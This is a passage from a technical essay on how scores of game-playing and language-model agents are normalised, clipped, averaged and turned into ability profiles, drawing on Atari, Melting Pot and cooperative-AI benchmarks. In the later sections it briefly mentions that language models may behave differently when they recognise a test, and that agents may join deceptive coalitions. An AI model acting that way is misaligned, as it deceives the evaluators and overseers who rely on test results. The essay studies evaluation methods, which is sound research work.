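Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo report a range for each game but do not rescale agents' scores by it. The table shows the rescaled scores for an agent with an AComp of 0.4 in each of three games, and for one with an AComp of 0.

| Game | Attainable range of AComp | 0.4 becomes | 0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1/2 to 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2/3 to 2/3 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
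| Pursuit game | −1 to 1/2 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

An AComp of 0.4 is closest to the top of the range in the pursuit game. But an AComp of 0, meaning no gain over a random opponent, is rescaled to 0.67 there because the range extends further below 0 than above it. A reader who saw only the 0.67 might think the agent had done fairly well. The rescaled scores also depend heavily on the upper bound. With the upper bound of 1 from Insa Cabrera's revised version, 0.4 would become 0.70 and 0 would become 0.50.

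A tester can rescale scores without moving zero by dividing positive scores by the upper bound and negative scores by the absolute value of the lower bound. This suits AComp and ACoop, because zero has a meaning in both. The score of 0.4 then becomes 0.80 in matching pennies and the pursuit game, and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma.

This rescaling gives steps above and below zero different weights. In the pursuit game, a rise of 0.1 in AComp adds 0.2 to a positive score but only 0.1 to a negative one. An agent that scores 0.25 against one opponent and −0.25 against another averages 0, but its rescaled scores are 0.5 and −0.25, which average 0.125. The method also exaggerates small scores when one bound is close to zero. If no agent can get an AComp above 0.01, an agent that gets 0.01 receives a perfect 1. For ordinary rewards, the result also depends on where the designer sets the zero point.

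### How the bounds can decide a ranking

Suppose agent A scores 8 in one game and 3 in another, agent B scores 6 and 4, and the lower bound is 0 in both games.

| Upper bounds | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.8 and 0.3, average 0.55 | 0.6 and 0.4, average 0.50 |
| 10 and 4 | 0.8 and 0.75, average 0.775 | 0.6 and 1, average 0.80 |

A leads with the first pair of bounds and B with the second, although neither agent has played differently. Averaging normalised scores weights each game by the inverse of its range's width, so a game with a narrower range has more influence. A's 2-point lead in the first game becomes 0.2 after normalisation. B's 1-point lead in the second game becomes more than 0.2 whenever that game's upper bound is below 5.

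This weighting can be justified when the bounds are exact, because a point counts for more in a game where few points are available. It is riskier when the bounds are estimated. If the true maximum of the second game is 6 but a poorly trained exploiter reaches only 4, B ranks first only because the maximum was underestimated.

Some benchmarks set the bounds from the contestants' own scores. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data-science competitions, gives the best model in each setting a 1 and the worst a 0. Under this rule, a third contestant's scores can change which of the other two ranks higher. If agent C scores 0 and 4 in the games above, the ranges are 0 to 8 and 3 to 4, and B beats A on average, 0.875 to 0.5. If C scores 10 and 0 instead, the ranges are 6 to 10 and 0 to 4, and A beats B, 0.625 to 0.5.

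Combining ranks instead of raw scores avoids the problem of games using different units. In tests with synthetic scores, *What are the best systems?* (2022) found that doubling the scores on a single task raised the error of a ranking based on averages to more than 90%, but did not change rankings built from the order of systems on each task. But ranks discard the distances between agents' scores, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out. If agents A and B each win one game, they tie on ranks however large either win is.

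### What equal scores leave open

Equal normalised scores mean that two agents, or one agent in two games, have covered the same share of the range, but the games may not have been equally hard. In matching pennies, an always-Head agent reaches the top of the AComp range by playing as player 1 against another always-Head agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, no fixed-action agent can reach the top, because an agent must behave differently once the opponent blames. The always-Head agent and an agent that reaches the top in the prisoner's dilemma would both get a normalised score of 1.

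For the same reason, equal scores are poor evidence of equal ability. Tešić and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 30% in one domain and 80% in another. Unless the two domains are equally difficult, nobody can conclude that the system is better at the second.

A further increase of 0.1 may also be worth more in one game than in another. In matching pennies, raising a normalised AComp by 0.1 takes one extra win in every ten steps, if the reward against the random agent stays the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, it takes 0.4 units less prison time per step. Both changes raise the score equally, but whether they are equally valuable depends on what the rewards represent.

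Even within one game, equal increases in score are not equally hard to achieve. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) criticizes scales that treat a rise from 0.8 to 0.89 as just as hard as one from 0.9 to 0.99. It replaces each score with a percentile, the share of a reference algorithm's runs that score no higher. If 60 of 100 reference runs fall between 0.5 and 0.6, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6 to the percentile. Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 might add only 0.05.

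Percentiles measure difficulty for the reference algorithm, so the choice of reference matters. To keep that choice from favouring any algorithm, the 2020 paper sets the weights by solving a game in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks the environment and reference that give that algorithm its worst score. The test covered 11 algorithms in 15 small environments, with 10,000 runs of each combination. Even with that many runs, only the top two were clearly distinguishable from the other nine, which could not be separated from one another.

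### Other reference points

A scale can end at scores other than the best and worst attainable in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat averages 1/3, and how good that score is depends on the reference used.

| Reference | Result of the always-Cooperate agent | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range of the game, −1 to 1 | 0.67 | comparing very different line-ups |
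| Range against tit-for-tat, −1/3 to 1/3 | 1 | judging play against known co-players |
| One-step equilibrium, −1/3 | 2/3 above it | games with two opposed players |
| Best joint total, 2/3 | reaches it | judging a group's welfare |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives a player the same average score, which is also its security level. This makes that score a good reference for whether an agent is competitive. In other games, equilibria can have different values. In the matching game with actions A and B, it is an equilibrium worth 1 for both players to always choose A, and an equilibrium worth 0 for both to choose by tossing a coin.

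A related reference point is the best fixed action in hindsight. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares a seller's profit with the profit from the best single price against the competitor's actual prices, but warns that this ignores how the competitor would have responded. The tit-for-tat example shows how misleading this can be. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, blaming throughout seems to offer 1 per round instead of 1/3, but in a real match tit-for-tat would have retaliated from the second round, and the average would have been −0.2.

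For judging a group, the natural top of the scale is the best joint outcome. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best total welfare to the welfare of the worst equilibrium. In a game about urban neighbourhoods from *Cities at Play* (2026), this ratio is (1 + δ)/(2δ), which is about 50 when δ is 0.01 and grows without limit as δ shrinks. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests comparing the welfare that people and language models reach in each game with that game's price of anarchy.

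"Price of anarchy" now has two uses. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) uses it for a simulated society's final welfare divided by the best possible welfare. Under this definition, 1 is still perfect, but worse outcomes give lower numbers instead of higher ones, and the final state doesn't have to be an equilibrium.

A ratio in either form needs a meaningful zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects who keep quiet serve 4 units of prison time in total, and two who blame each other serve 6, so the price of anarchy is 1.5. On the rescaled rewards, the totals are 2/3 and −2/3, which give a meaningless ratio of −1. Adding 1 to every reward changes the ratio to 2. *ToMPO* (2025) divides the actual total by the best total and replaces negative results with 0. In the rescaled dilemma, this gives 0 whether one or both players blame the other, although the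 pair does better when only one does. Min-max normalisation of the joint total gives 0 when both players blame, 0.5 when one does and 1 when neither does, regardless of the zero point.

Adding up rewards also assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to every player. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) avoid this assumption in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Their contest for language-model agents succeeds the Melting Pot contest, and an agent's score in it depends on the proportion of players who follow cooperative strategies. The designers have to decide beforehand what counts as cooperative, which is easier when a scenario is built around a choice to join a collective action or stay out than when it is open-ended.

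Human players are a useful reference for testing whether an agent can match people, or when nobody knows the maximum score. For Atari games, researchers usually set random play to 0 and a human score to 1, as *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still does. The human score may be far below the maximum. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports Alien scores of 228 for the random agent, 7,128 for the human and 7,022 for its own agent, whose normalised score was therefore 0.98. In Assault, the scores were 222, 742 and 29,091, so the agent's normalised score was 55.6.

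Such outliers can dominate an average. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent whose mean score over 26 Atari games was 1.46, apparently well above human level. They split the games into 13 where earlier agents had reached about 75% of the human score or more, and 13 where those agents had scored lower. On the 13 harder games, the agent scored lowest of all the agents compared, and its average was 21 times lower than on the easier ones.

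Lim and colleagues propose the harmonic mean of the two groups' averages, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Averages of 1 and 10 give 1.82, while averages of 5.5 and 5.5 give 5.5, although the ordinary mean is 5.5 in both cases. The formula does not work if one average is negative, which can happen when an agent does worse than random. It is more common to average only the middle half of the scores, as *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* does, but Lim and colleagues object that this can remove whole games from the result.

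An expert program is a better reference for measuring how much performance a generalist loses by training on many tasks. In *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Narendra, Maribjonov and colleagues (2026) train robot arms to pick, place and open things. They set a random policy's score to 0 and set the score of an expert, or of an agent trained on that one task, to 1. An agent trained on all tasks that scores 0.9 has lost a tenth of the specialist's advantage over the random policy.

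### Clipping at 0 and 1

Some researchers clip normalised scores, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this with human-normalised scores. Clipping stops one game from dominating the average. For example, scores of 0.98 in Alien and 55.6 in Assault average 28.3 before clipping and 0.99 after. Clipped scores are a sensible measure of how close an agent comes to human level across games, but a poor measure of progress, because an agent that went from 1.25 to 4.54 in Breakout would show no improvement.

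The optimality gap, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), has the same limitation, as Lim and colleagues note. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a threshold, usually 1, with scores above the threshold counted as having no shortfall. If the threshold is 1 and no score can exceed it, the gap is 1 minus the mean and adds no information beyond the mean.

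Even with proven bounds on the expected score, a measured score can fall outside the scale because a short run may be lucky. Clipping measured scores to the scale before averaging them introduces a bias. For example, if an agent's true score is 1, the top of the scale, and two runs give 0.9 and 1.1, their average is correct, but clipping 1.1 to 1 lowers the average to 0.95. It is better to average the unclipped scores and report the uncertainty.

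When the bounds are estimated, a score outside the 0 to 1 range is useful evidence that a reference agent did not reach the best or worst attainable score. The 26 Melting Pot contest entries that Tešić and colleagues analysed averaged about 1.2. Clipping their scores at 1 would have hidden the weakness of the upper reference and many of the differences between entries. In *VS-Bench*, clipping at 0 would have hidden that some models did worse than random.

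Clipping normalized scores doesn't correct them when the random agent outscores the human. If a human scores 10 and a random agent scores 20, an agent that scores 30 gets a normalized score of (30 − 20)/(10 − 20) = −1, although it beat both. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* caps the gap to human level at 1 in such cases, so this agent would count as no better than random.

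### Ability profiles instead of one average

An average can hide large differences between environments even when every score is on the same scale, as it did in the Melting Pot contest. Trivedi and colleagues report that the top two teams excelled in a few environments and did very badly in others, and that the winner had written a separate policy by hand for each environment. In one video, two evaluated agents eliminate the only bot and then share the territory. The organisers concluded that ranking the teams separately in each environment would have stopped anyone from winning by excelling in only a few.

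Tešić and colleagues tried to replace the average with a profile of cooperative abilities. The organisers had marked which of 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, were present in each of the 51 test scenarios. Some demands always occurred together, so Tešić and colleagues dropped the duplicates. They also dropped demands that were not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, coping with time pressure, treating newcomers well, and fitting in as a visitor among a majority of bots.

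They then averaged each entry's scores over blocks of five episodes, rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1, and fitted a separate Bayesian model to each entry. The model gives the entry one ability for each demand and a "base chance" for when a demand is absent. It predicts the score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one per demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is absent, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another.

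For example, an entry from Team 1, the leader by average score, has an estimated base chance of 0.84 and an estimated reciprocity of 0.42. An entry from Team 4 has estimates of 0.81 and 0.83.

| Demands in the scenario | Predicted score, Team 1 entry | Predicted score, Team 4 entry |
|---|---|---|
| None of the seven | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The Team 1 entry does better than the Team 4 entry in scenarios that require no cooperation, but worse in those that require reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely, with high-scoring entries tending to have a high base chance while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. They suggest that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

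Tešić and colleagues tested each model by fitting it to 80% of an entry's data and predicting the rest. For most entries, the model predicted scores better than simply guessing the entry's average. Two general-purpose prediction methods, XGBoost and tabPFN, did slightly better but don't produce an ability profile. Every method predicted poorly for several entries, and the researchers interpreted an entry's profile only if their model explained more than a quarter of the variation in its scores.

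This test is weaker than it may seem because the data were split by blocks of episodes rather than by scenario, so blocks from the same scenario could appear on both sides of the split. The results show that the demands help predict further episodes of familiar scenarios, but not how well a profile predicts results in a new scenario. Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, so estimates of the corresponding abilities are uncertain. The model also does not account for differences between environments, and nobody has yet checked whether the profiles carry over to tests other than Melting Pot. Still, unlike an average on its own, a profile yields predictions that further matches could prove wrong.

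### Measuring properties instead of outcomes

Some researchers in cooperative AI would go further and stop basing evaluations of agents on results in standard games. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that testing advanced agents on the prisoner's dilemma again is unlikely to show how they will behave in the real world. Standard games are too simple to generalise from, and in complicated games it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models react to the wording of a game, were probably trained on text about the famous ones, and may behave differently when they recognise a test. An agent that is bad at pursuing goals may also cooperate by accident.

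The evidence for that last point dates from 2024, and newer models are much more capable, as the perfect scores in the moral hazard game suggest. The other objections still apply, and better bounds do not resolve them. For example, a model that cooperates because it recognises the prisoner's dilemma gets the same normalised score as one that would cooperate in any setting.

Tilli proposes using many different tasks to measure each property that might explain cooperation. The five groups of properties are motives such as altruism or spite, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, responses to norms, and strategic ability. A second line of research would establish how each property affects what happens when agents interact. One existing result is that language-model agents manage a shared resource more sustainably when they consider what would happen if everybody acted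 as they do.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) keeps the standard games but chooses them more systematically. Earlier benchmarks often used a single game or only social dilemmas, and neglected cases where agents fail simply because they don't coordinate. *GT-HarmBench* derives a small, complete set of structures from all games with two players and two actions, and matches AI risks to them. This addresses the complaint about narrow coverage but not the one about wording.

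The main difficulty for the property approach is inferring how groups will behave from the properties of individual agents. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that inspecting agents one at a time misses much of what populations do, since an agent that would not deceive anyone on its own may join a coalition that does. The conference version of Tilli's argument, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, therefore includes properties that appear only in relation to other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the link between individual properties and system-level safety among the research it wants to fund, so that link is still largely unknown.

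A test may not measure the property it is said to measure, as AComp showed with anticipation. Testers face the same problem with exploitability, one of the strategic properties on Tilli's list, whenever they have to rely on a trained exploiter.

Tilli accepts that simulated games can still test predictions made from properties, and this seems the best use for games with known bounds. For example, a profile that describes an agent as hard to exploit is wrong if a well-trained exploiter can push the agent's score close to the bottom of the attainable range.
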